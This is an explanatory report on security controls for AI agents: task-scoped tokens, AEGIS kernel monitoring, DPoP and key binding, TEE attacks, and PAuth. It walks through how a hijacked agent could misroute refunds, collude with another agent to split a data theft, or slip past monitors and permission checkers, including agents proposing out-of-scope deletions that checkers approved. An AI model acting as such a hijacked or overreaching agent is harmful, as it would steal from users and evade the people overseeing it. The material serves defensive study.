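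The task token in the earlier £40 refund walk-through is narrower. It fixes the order and the amount, and the payments service won't refund an order twice. But the token doesn't fix the recipient. If the service lets the caller choose an account, a hijacked agent could send the customer's £40 to an attacker and still pass every check. Stack Overflow's *ai agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) lists a refund sent to the wrong party among the harms an agent can cause through legitimate operations.

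The retailer could close this gap by always refunding the card that paid for the order. Other gaps need permissions that cover more of an operation's details. PAuth checks those details. According to Hagverdiyev, all 634 adversarial calls in its tests led to a request for the user's permission.

But exact details can't remove all of the risk when a user leaves an agent some choice. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much risk remains in a batch of payments. A finance agent has to make one payment of 12 units and three of 4 units each. The payer won't be available while the agent works, so they approve the options in advance. Each payment may go to its original recipient or to one alternative, but no more than one of the four may go to the alternative. Someone later decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payments fall due before the payment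 service can verify that decision.

One way to enforce the rule is to cap the total paid to alternative recipients. The cap must be at least 12 units to allow the largest permitted change. But a hijacked agent could then pay 12 units to the old recipient and 4 units to each of the other three alternatives. All 24 units would go to the wrong people, and every payment would match one the payer had approved.

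A better rule allows only one payment to an alternative recipient. The attacker can still send the 12 units to the old recipient and one payment of 4 to an alternative, so 16 units go to the wrong recipients. No control can do better with the same information. Those payments, together with the two correct ones, are what an honest agent would make if someone had decided to change the second recipient instead, so the payment service can't refuse them without also refusing an approved plan.

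When each alternative payment has the same amount as the original, the general result is simple. If the payer allows *q* changes, the most that can go to the wrong recipients is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments:

q = 1: 12 + 4 = 16

q = 2: 12 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 24

Allowing one more change in this batch would therefore put all the money at risk. The count limit was a modest improvement in larger batches. In trials with 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could change, it reduced the worst-case loss by 10 to 17 per cent compared with the cap on amounts. In another 760 cases, each with one payment that could change, the reduction was 2.7 per cent.

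If the service can verify which plan the payer chose before it sends the money, it can refuse every payment that belongs to another plan, which removes the risk. Zheng and colleagues therefore separate payments that must go out early from those that can wait for verification. An attestation report on the agent's server wouldn't make this check possible, because it contains nothing about the payer's decision.

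### Attesting behaviour

People who favour attestation can reply that it can cover more than the platform. Proof-of-guardrail, for example, attests that a safety check ran beside the agent. A more ambitious approach is to collect signed evidence of what the agent does. Li and three colleagues propose this in *Attestation is All You Need*, which calls it behavioural attestation and introduces a system called AEGIS.

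AEGIS is for research clusters, where many users share storage and machines, and a scheduler called Slurm assigns their jobs. The researchers are most concerned about a hijacked agent that leaks data through its connection to the company hosting its language model. The cluster has to allow this connection, and because the connection is encrypted, network monitors can't read what is sent.

Each agent starts with a profile of what its task requires. The profile can list the files the agent may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, the amount of data it may send and the other agents it may share data with. A user can write the profile, adapt a template or have a language model derive one from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

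While an agent works, AEGIS records the agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. The agent's code can't easily avoid this monitoring, because it needs system calls to do almost anything outside its own memory.

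Once a second, a collector on the machine signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to a central verifier. The bundle contains the files the agent accessed, the amount of data it moved and a hash of its process state. The verifier compares this evidence with the profile. It also compares agents with each other, because two agents could divide a theft so that neither appears to do anything unusual. It raises an alert if one agent writes to a shared location and another soon reads from it.

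AEGIS slows the agent down after a minor violation, removes its access to shared storage after a moderate one, and suspends the job after a severe one. After a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

### What AEGIS detected

In tests on a real cluster machine, AEGIS detected each of four attacks in all three trials. The attacks used poisoned shared files, a temporary folder shared with another user's job, a compromised tool, and two cooperating agents. The median time to detection was about 500 milliseconds, mostly because reports came once a second and the attacks began halfway between them. With reports every 100 milliseconds, detection took about 50 milliseconds, and with reports every 10 seconds it took 5 seconds.

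The agents sent a median of 50 to 519 bytes before detection, depending on the attack. That would be a trivial amount of scientific data, but some passwords and API keys fit into 50 bytes. The figures are small partly because the test attacks tried to send so little. A program with a one-gigabit connection could send about 60 megabytes in half a second.

A separate test ran AEGIS on scripted sequences of events, with and without signatures. These signatures are a list of known patterns in injected text, unrelated to the cryptographic signatures on the evidence. AEGIS detected all four attacks with the list but only three without it, missing the compromised tool. The result without the list is the better guide to how AEGIS would handle an unfamiliar attack because, according to the paper, attackers can evade pattern matching by rewording injected text.

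AEGIS also missed one attack when it ran without its limits on data volume, without its check for sensitive files, or without its comparison between agents. A profile that contained only permitted file paths detected none of the four attacks. Conventional tools for preventing data leaks, auditing files and isolating programs each detected two.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows totalling 42 actions. That sample is small enough that, if the actions were independent, a true false-alarm rate of 7 per cent per action would still produce no alarms about one time in twenty. The researchers also wrote both the workflows and the profiles. In practice, a scientist exploring new data might often open a file that nobody had listed in the profile.

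The central verifier used less than 0.06 per cent of processor time at the one-second setting. Monitoring system calls adds more overhead. In tests that only repeated a single type of call, it made opening files 24 per cent slower and reading them 28 per cent slower. In simulations with more realistic mixtures of work, overhead was 1.1 per cent for 10 agents and 4.0 per cent for 500.

### Refusing and detecting

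A narrow permission stops a request before it has any effect, whereas AEGIS detects a violation that has already begun. A payments service can send a £400 refund within half a second, and suspending the agent afterwards won't bring the money back. But if a data theft would take an hour, stopping it after half a second prevents nearly all of the loss.

The controls also differ in which actions they cover. Gateways and services check only the requests that reach them. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) points out that a tool call can pass every check above the operating system, and the tool can then read a credentials file and send it to an attacker. Monitoring in the kernel would record both the read and the transfer.

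*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, rates kernel-level enforcement as the hardest kind to bypass. But although the kernel can block specific files, addresses and system calls, it has too little information about what an action means to determine whether it fits the user's intent. The specification therefore recommends kernel-level enforcement as a backstop beside a gateway or similar control. The table applies this comparison to the refund agent, supposing the retailer used both a narrow task permission and monitoring like that in AEGIS.

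| What the hijacked agent does | Narrow permission | Monitoring of system calls |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a £400 refund on another order | The payments service refuses it | Records an ordinary connection to the payments service |
| Sends the permitted £40 to an attacker's account | The payments service allows it, unless it checks the account | Records the same ordinary connection |
| Runs a command that copies a credentials file to an unknown address | Doesn't apply, because no request reaches the gateway or service | Detects it after it starts, if the profile excludes the file or the address |
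| Leaves data in a shared folder for another hijacked agent | Doesn't apply, for the same reason | Detects it when the other agent reads the data |

The narrow permission provides most of the protection for an agent that can only call a few services through a gateway. Monitoring is more valuable for a coding or research agent that runs its own commands, because many of its actions never leave the machine. Neither control stops the harm in the second row unless someone has specified the right recipient.

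AEGIS also assumes that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are sound. An attacker who controlled the kernel could falsify the evidence before the collector signed it. Platform attestation can't detect the hijacking, but it helps here because measured boot can show that the machine loaded the approved kernel and, if the organisation also measures the collector, that it loaded the approved one.

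The case for attestation also depends on per-task limits. Evidence that an agent opened a file is of little use until someone has decided whether the task requires that file, and AEGIS takes this decision from the profile. If the profile is too permissive, the verifier will report that a hijacked agent is complying with it. *Attestation is All You Need* calls this the system's main limitation and says that a person still needs to review the profiles where security matters most.

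## Which control stops stolen credentials and altered software?

A hijacked agent still runs the right software and uses its own credentials, so a service can limit the damage by checking the details of each request. Task limits give weaker protection when someone steals the credentials or replaces the software. A thief who copies the retailer's task token can use it to refund £40 on order 1187 until the token expires at 10:05. That loss is small, but if the agent normally obtains tokens in its own name, without an employee's approval, an altered version can keep requesting properly scoped tokens and misusing them.

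### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from hundreds of companies' systems. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent made by Salesloft that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies connected Drift to other software, such as Salesforce, where many keep their sales and support records. Salesloft held the tokens for these connections.

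Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and obtained the customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft had kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so a break-in there also put the cloud environment at risk.

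Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker exported large volumes of Salesforce data from at least 8 to 18 August. The attacker queried support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities, then searched the data for passwords and for access keys to other cloud services. The researchers believe finding these credentials was the main aim. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

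Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the attacker may not have reached the data of some of them. When CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had publicly said the attacks affected them, including more than 20 that sell security products.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens and its refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. Mandiant finished its work on 30 September and found no continuing compromise. In March 2026, the company, by then called Clari + Salesloft, announced that it would gradually retire Drift. Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026)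 presents the retirement as a product decision and doesn't mention the theft.

None of these accounts describes anyone hijacking Drift's language model. The attacker used Drift's authority from other computers, without needing Drift to do anything.

### What stopped the attacker at Okta

The stolen tokens included some from two security companies, Okta and Zscaler. Zscaler lost customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. It had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons, but its token was still active during the attack. The company had planned to retire the token by the end of August, waiting so it could confirm that the token was no longer in use.

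The attacker's attempts failed at Okta. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits a rule that let its Salesforce system accept connections only from approved internet addresses. Drift's servers used a published range of addresses, and the attacker connected from outside it. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that setting up such rules is slow manual work that needs input from every supplier. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the same controls protected Okta again in late October, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight.

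Nobody has tested how per-task authorisation would have changed the outcome, so its effect can only be inferred. A permission that ended with each task would probably have left Zscaler with no active Drift token to steal. A token for one sales contact's record wouldn't have allowed the attacker to export thousands of support cases. But the attacker had entered the environment where Drift ran, and might have been able to request new tokens the same way Drift did. In that case, narrow permissions would have slowed the theft and made it easier to notice, but might not have prevented it.

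Okta's address rule was a simple way to tie a token to its rightful user. It depended on where a request came from, so it probably wouldn't have stopped an attacker who sent requests through Drift's own servers. Sender-constrained tokens depend on a cryptographic key instead.

### How DPoP ties a token to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a method that works with ordinary web requests. For the £40 refund, it would work as follows.

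1. The agent creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks the authorisation server for a token, it includes the public key and a message signed with the private key.
2. The authorisation server checks the signature and issues a token tied to the public key, usually by putting a fingerprint of that key in the token.
3. Before it sends the refund request, the agent signs a new short message, called a proof. The proof includes the public key and these details:

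```
method:      POST
address:     payments service, /refunds
created:     10:01:00
proof ID:    8c2f...
token hash:  51ab...
```

4. The payments service checks the signature, then confirms that the proof is recent, that its details match the request and the token, and that its public key matches the fingerprint in the token.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a new proof without the private key. If the log also contains a proof, the thief can resend both to the same address until the proof expires, usually within seconds or minutes. The service can reject the repeat if it stores the IDs of proofs it has already accepted.

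The proof and the task token protect against different changes. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, where the refund amount would normally appear, so a thief with a copied request could change £40 to £400 without invalidating the proof. The payments service will still refuse the altered request if the task token allows only £40.

The service also has to enforce the key check. Fett and colleagues warn that a service without DPoP support would most likely accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token, because software that follows token standards ignores fields it doesn't recognise. A company could issue sender-constrained tokens to every agent and still have services that accept stolen ones.

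### Mutual TLS and workload proof tokens

In mutual TLS, the agent uses the private key that matches its certificate to sign data from the opening exchange of a connection. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes how an authorisation server can tie an access token to that certificate. The payments service then accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate.

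Mutual TLS sends no separate proof that a thief could find in a log, and it protects the whole request from changes in transit. But this protection ends at any proxy that terminates the TLS connection.

A newer method keeps the proof with each message and adds the agent's identity. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses two tokens. The identity token names the workload and contains its public key. The proof token, signed with the matching private key, contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. If the request carries a transaction token or another token that conveys a user's authority, the proof token must also contain a hash of that token.

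These hashes prevent a thief from combining tokens from different requests. Suppose an attacker captures the refund agent's identity and proof tokens, and has stolen a task token from another agent. If the attacker attaches the stolen task token to the captured proof, the request will fail because the token's hash doesn't match the one in the proof. The draft also forbids the service from using a bearer token in the same request to decide what the caller may do. Otherwise, a thief could rely on the bearer token without needing a key.

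The proof token doesn't cover the request body either, so Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn that it won't stop a malicious proxy from changing an amount in the request. Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative, HTTP Message Signatures, in which the agent also signs a hash of the body. They also note that one common form of SPIFFE identity, the JWT-SVID, is a short-lived bearer credential, so an organisation with a workload identity system can still issue credentials that a thief can copy and use.

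| Method | What the agent signs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP | Method, address, time and a hash of the access token | A thief changes the body, or resends the request before the proof expires |
| Mutual TLS | Data from the opening of the connection | A proxy ends the connection, so the proof doesn't reach the service |
| Workload proof token | Recipient, expiry time and hashes of the identity and other tokens | A proxy changes the body, or a thief resends the request before the proof expires |
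| HTTP Message Signatures | Method, request path, identity token and a hash of the body | A thief resends the request, if the service accepts repeats |

Okta argues that DPoP prevents the kind of replay used in the Drift attacks. Okta sells software that supports DPoP, but its reasoning is sound if the attacker copied only the tokens. If Salesloft would have stored the private keys beside the tokens, the attacker could have copied both, and DPoP might not have stopped the replay. The security chiefs at Okta and Zscaler told CyberScoop that they didn't know how the attacker had extracted the tokens, so the effect of key binding in this case can only be inferred.

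### Malicious code on the agent's machine

An organisation can make a key much harder to copy by keeping it in a security chip or another protected store. The agent sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signature without revealing the key. But if the chip accepts requests from the agent's account, it will also sign for malware that runs under that account.

Fett and colleagues say that DPoP's security is no longer guaranteed once an attacker can run code as part of the client. Even if the attacker can't extract the key, they can create valid proofs while the client is online and use them on the same machine or send them to another one.

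The agent's software chooses the time in each proof, so malicious code could also sign a batch of proofs with future times and copy them elsewhere for later use. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls. The service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent nonce from the service, which an attacker can't predict. Short-lived access tokens also help, because each proof contains a hash of one token and so can't be signed before that token exists.

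With those precautions, the attacker can use the key only while they have access to the machine. This is an improvement over a bearer token, which someone can steal in a minute and use from anywhere for months. It gives the organisation more time to notice the intrusion, and removing the attacker from the machine ends their access to the key.

### Releasing keys only to approved software

Attestation can also limit which program gets the key. In the £40 refund walk-through, the agent created a key pair inside its trusted execution environment (TEE), and the private key never has to leave the TEE. The identity service checked a report from the TEE before it issued a credential tied to the agent's key.

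An organisation can encrypt an existing secret, such as an API key for an old payments system, and have a key service release the decryption key only to approved software. This is useful because many older services accept nothing better than an API key. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe such keys as a main target of state-sponsored thieves because they provide lasting and often broad access.

Either arrangement would stop the lookalike agent, because its measurement differs from the approved one. Malware elsewhere on the server can't read the approved agent's key from memory or make a chip sign with it. But the malware may be able to send the agent false tasks through its normal interface, so the authorisation server still has to confirm who requested each task.

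This protection has several limits:

- If the approved agent has a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the TEE, the attacker can use the key and the startup measurement won't change.
- An administrator could start an old version of the agent with a known flaw, unless the organisation has removed that version's measurement from its approved list.
- Removing a measurement doesn't take back a key that the service has already released. The organisation also has to revoke the credential or wait for it to expire.

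Attested key release might have helped in the Drift case, though again this is inference. If Salesloft had encrypted the tokens and released the decryption key only to approved Drift software, an attacker who copied its stored data couldn't have read them. The control would have helped much less if the attacker had exploited Drift itself.

The attacker had access to GitHub, where some companies run the automated workflows that build their software and record its approved measurement. An attacker who controlled those workflows could add malicious code before the measurement, and the verifier would then accept the altered software. Salesloft doesn't report that this happened, but an organisation that relies on attestation has to protect its build system as carefully as its servers.

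### Physical attacks on TEEs

This protection works only if the processor's secrets stay secure. In 2025, three sets of results showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat it with inexpensive equipment.

Battering RAM and WireTap, published within a few weeks of each other, used devices placed between the processor and memory on servers with older DDR4 memory. Both worked against Intel SGX, and Battering RAM also worked against AMD SEV-SNP. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, which extended this kind of attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory.

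The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail affected Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including AMD's newer Ciphertext Hiding protection. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000 for such a device. SC Media attributes the weakness to deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who can watch the encrypted traffic can learn about the data from these repetitions.

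The researchers extracted secret keys, sometimes including the attestation keys of fully updated machines that still had trusted status. An attacker with such an attestation key can sign a report about software that isn't running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the researchers forged a TDX report with meaningless measurements and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can also use extracted keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs. The researchers showed that AI work could run outside the protected area and still pass attestation.

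For attested key release, a forged report is more serious than the exposure of one server's memory. Suppose the retailer's key service accepts the approved measurement from any genuine Intel processor. An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key and sign a report containing that measurement. The key service would then give the attacker the payments credential without anyone touching the retailer's own machines.

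The retailer can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from servers it has registered. The attacker would then need physical access to one of those servers. This is another reason for the relying party to check whose machine sent the report, as well as what the machine has loaded.

### How Intel and AMD replied

Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither company plans to fix the weakness. Both regard physical attacks on the connection to memory as outside what their products are meant to prevent. According to the forum post, Intel can't correct the memory encryption with a processor update, and AMD plans no firmware updates. Organisations with affected servers therefore have to rely on locks, cameras and control over who may enter the data centre.

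The companies' position is consistent with their stated limits, but those limits are easy to miss. Georgia Tech's summary, *TEE.fail*, describes TEEs as a way to reduce the need to trust remote servers that gives protection even when an attacker fully controls the host. An organisation could reasonably conclude that it no longer has to trust its cloud provider. However, a TEE protects against an administrator who controls the host's software remotely, but not against a provider that attaches a device to its own server or a technician who does so without the provider's knowledge.

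TEE.fail also doesn't help a remote attacker, such as the one who stole Drift's tokens. Remote attacks are probably the more common danger for most companies.

### Who each control keeps out

The table compares the controls for the refund agent, assuming every service enforces them correctly. The last column applies when the agent's key exists in readable form only inside an attested TEE.

| Attacker | Narrow, short-lived token | Token tied to a key | Key available only to attested software |
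|---|---|---|---|
| Remote thief with a copied token | Can use it within its scope until it expires | Kept out, unless they also copied the key | Kept out, and has little chance of copying the key |
| Insider who controls the agent's server | Can use any token the agent can obtain | Can sign with the key | Kept out, unless the approved software has a flaw |
| Insider who can approve software | Can use any token the altered agent can obtain | Can have the altered agent sign with the key | Can approve a malicious version |
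| Cloud provider's administrator, working remotely | Can use any token the agent can obtain | Can sign with the key or copy it from memory | Kept out, if the TEE works as specified |
| Person with physical access to the server | Can use any token they extract | Can use any key they extract | Not kept out on the affected processors |

None of these controls can easily stop an insider who can approve software, because the verifier accepts whatever that person approves. Requiring a second employee to review each new measurement would help, provided the insider can't alter the software after the review.

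Task permissions still limit what an attacker can do after obtaining the agent's key. If the authorisation server requires an employee to approve every refund, the attacker can't issue one without that approval. But the attacker can still read the customer messages that pass through the altered agent, because the agent has to read them to do its job.

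## Can the right permissions for a task be worked out in advance?

Per-task authorisation only works if somebody knows which permissions a task needs. That is easy when an employee asks an agent to refund £40 on order 1187, because the request names the action, the amount and the order. But if the employee writes "sort out the complaint about order 1187", the agent has to read the complaint, which a stranger wrote, before anyone can know whether it needs to issue a refund, send a replacement or correct an address.

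The main objection to per-task authorisation is that someone has to turn each request into exact permissions. A hijacked agent can misuse permissions that are too broad, and an agent whose permissions are too narrow can't finish its work. Kasselman and colleagues' draft leaves this translation to each organisation and sets no format for the resulting policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that nobody can directly check whether such a translation is correct. The policy would have to match the request on every possible action, and a request in ordinary language often has no single meaning to compare it with.

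The main options differ in who sets the permissions:

| Who sets the permissions | What the agent may do about the complaint |
|---|---|
| An administrator, with a template for the role | Anything a support agent may do, on any order |
| A person who approves each call | One action at a time, when the person clicks "approve" |
| A model that writes a policy from the request | Whatever the model predicts the task will need |
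| The services, each working from the request | The exact calls that the request implies, and nothing else without the user's consent |

### Role templates and predicted permissions

A template is the simplest option because an administrator writes it once for each role, but it has to cover every task in that role. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 tasks from a fictional company. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. Compared with giving an agent all 15, templates for each department cut the total permissions, weighted by risk, by 27.9 per cent. Adding a small language model that predicted permissions from the text of each task raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent.

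The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it also counts permissions that the task needed. In the main comparison, Noyan's model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of 100 test tasks and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld too much in 11 per cent and granted too much in 42 per cent. Neither model, at any setting, met the standard for practical use that Noyan had set before the tests, which required that fewer than 10 per cent of tasks lack a necessary permission and that precision be at least 90 per cent.

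Noyan's permissions also specify only operators, so even a perfect prediction couldn't limit the agent to order 1187. But the predicting model is given the task description before the agent has read anything else, so a customer's message can't influence the prediction unless the employee pastes it into the task.

### People approve almost everything

Asking a person to approve each call delays the decision until the details are known, but this helps only if the person reads the request. The evidence suggests that people often don't. Most of it comes from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands or change files.

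Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

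The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Developers were least likely to approve access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, but 21 per cent often did.

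Warning people about the risks may not help much. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Part of the problem is that prompts can show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) linked 105 of 290 incident reports to weaknesses in user review. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't reveal what the file will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

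People seem to pay more attention to larger, more readable proposals. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, but only 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. They probably rejected many of the plans for being unhelpful rather than dangerous, but they must have read them to object. An employee's approval is therefore more likely to be useful if the request is "refund £40 on order 1187" than if it is the series of calls that carries out the refund.

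### Letting a model approve the calls

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, has a separate model check each action. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. But an action can be outside the task without looking dangerous.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested permission checkers in coding agents on 128 tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 54 per cent of the out-of-scope actions its agent proposed, compared with 80 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93 per cent for OpenAI's Codex.

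The cause was mostly missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any tool. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved the action. Stronger models didn't reliably help, which makes sense because they weren't given the missing rules either.

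The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and type of component. On the same actions, the share the checkers wrongly approved fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and the share of legitimate actions they wrongly blocked fell from 10–42 per cent to 2–3 per cent. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

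This is close to a best case because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key. A real user would have to know the rule and remember to write it down. But a rule such as "delete only your own files" applies to many tasks, so an administrator could write it once. Templates are still useful alongside task permissions because they can supply the limits that users take for granted.

### Policies written by models

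A model can write a policy at the start of a task for ordinary software to enforce, instead of judging each call itself. The policy then stays the same whatever the agent reads, and a person can review it beforehand. However, the policy can have errors that aren't obvious.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, asked models to turn written rules into Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses for agents' tools. Across 375 test scenarios, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 produced valid Cedar more than 97 per cent of the time. But only 33.6 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 30.7 per cent of Opus 5's passed every check on what the policy should allow and refuse. Each model had one attempt and no feedback. Two smaller models that the researchers trained for this task reached 46.9 and 48.0 per cent.

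One of their examples shows how an error can escape notice. A company lets its finance managers pay approved invoices during business hours. Managers on the corporate network may also pay unapproved invoices, but only during the same hours. The obvious way to write this is to put the network exception in a separate rule. But that rule overrides the limit on hours as well as the need for approval, so managers on the corporate network can issue payments at midnight.

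*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes other recurring mistakes. A model may turn "the assigned nurse" into a rule that covers every nurse. When a policy was meant to prohibit an action, a model working in a single attempt got it wrong 62.5 per cent of the time, often by leaving out the prohibition.

These tests used organisations' standing rules, which tend to be more complicated than permission for a single refund, so error rates may be lower for simple tasks. But making the models stricter wouldn't remove the errors. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) summarises a benchmark in which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that the tasks didn't need.

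*MetaPermit* (2026) gives the model a smaller role. The model answers five questions about each call: did the user ask for an action, is the aim clear, could the action do harm, does the task need this tool, and do the details of the call match the aim? The decision is then worked out from these answers using fixed rules. An administrator can read and test the rules, but a wrong answer from the model will still lead to a wrong decision.

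### How PAuth works out the expected calls

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system in which the services that receive an agent's requests work out the permissions for its task. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit-card balance from their Chase bank account, and the balance is $400.

1. The user reviews and signs the task, so the agent can't change its wording. Software beside the agent sends the signed task to Citi and Chase, with descriptions of both banks' tools.
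2. Each bank's own language model translates the task into a short program, using a restricted form of the Python programming language. The model sees only the task and the tool descriptions, so text on a web page can't mislead it.
3. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine each call to that bank. The result is called a slice. Chase's slice describes the transfer it should expect:

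```
Chase.transfer(
  from:    the user's Chase account,
  to:      Citi,
  amount:  Citi.getBalance(user) / 4
)
```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns it in an envelope, a signed record of the value and where it came from:

```
value:      400
source:     Citi.getBalance(user)
signed by:  Citi
```

5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, puts the balance into its formula and compares the result with the request:

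```
expected:  400 / 4 = 100, to Citi
request:   100, to Citi            accepted
request:   101, to Citi            not accepted
request:   100, to someone else    not accepted
```

When a request doesn't match, Chase asks the user whether to allow it. A hijacked agent can't justify the extra dollar by claiming the balance was $404, because it can't forge Citi's signature.

PAuth can handle amounts that nobody could have written into a scope beforehand, because Chase has the formula before the balance is known. A slice can also contain conditions. In one shopping task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest item under $80. The bank would pay only if signed envelopes from the shop showed that the item was within budget and in the cart, and that the payment equalled the cart's total.

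Some values can't come from a formula. If the user asks the agent to email "the third address in my contacts file", PAuth inserts a placeholder that no value can match, so the email service will ask the user. The agent can avoid the interruption by looking up the address first and adding it to the task before the user signs. The user then has to notice if an attacker has changed the file.

### The AuthBench results

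Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, which they built by adapting tasks from AgentDojo and adding five shopping tasks. (The AuthBench that Tu and Tu summarise is unrelated.) It has 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which change an amount or recipient, use a tool that the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without interrupting the user and blocked all 634 adversarial calls.

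The perfect score on ordinary tasks depended on careful wording. The researchers had rewritten many of AgentDojo's tasks to include missing details. For example, one original task asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in Slack, and the rewritten version named her and the two channels. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question to the user.

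"Blocked" here also means that the service asks the user for approval. If people approve nearly every prompt, a hijacked agent could sometimes get its $101 payment by requesting it and waiting for the user to approve. PAuth's prompts should be easier to answer well because they are rarer and name the amount and the recipient, but the experiment didn't test how people respond to them.

PAuth also assumes that connections are secure and that the user sees the real task on their screen. Four further assumptions are harder to guarantee:

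- The task has only one reasonable meaning. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which an agent could reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm.
- Each service is honest about its own data. Citi could report a false balance, and Chase would accept it.
- The service's model translates the task correctly.
- The user reads every task carefully before signing it.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 for the main tests and three other models on parts of the benchmark, and found no translation errors. They argue that an error would usually be safe because a wrong slice will rarely match the exact call an attacker wants. This argument is persuasive for random mistakes, but less so for a misunderstanding that an attacker could predict.

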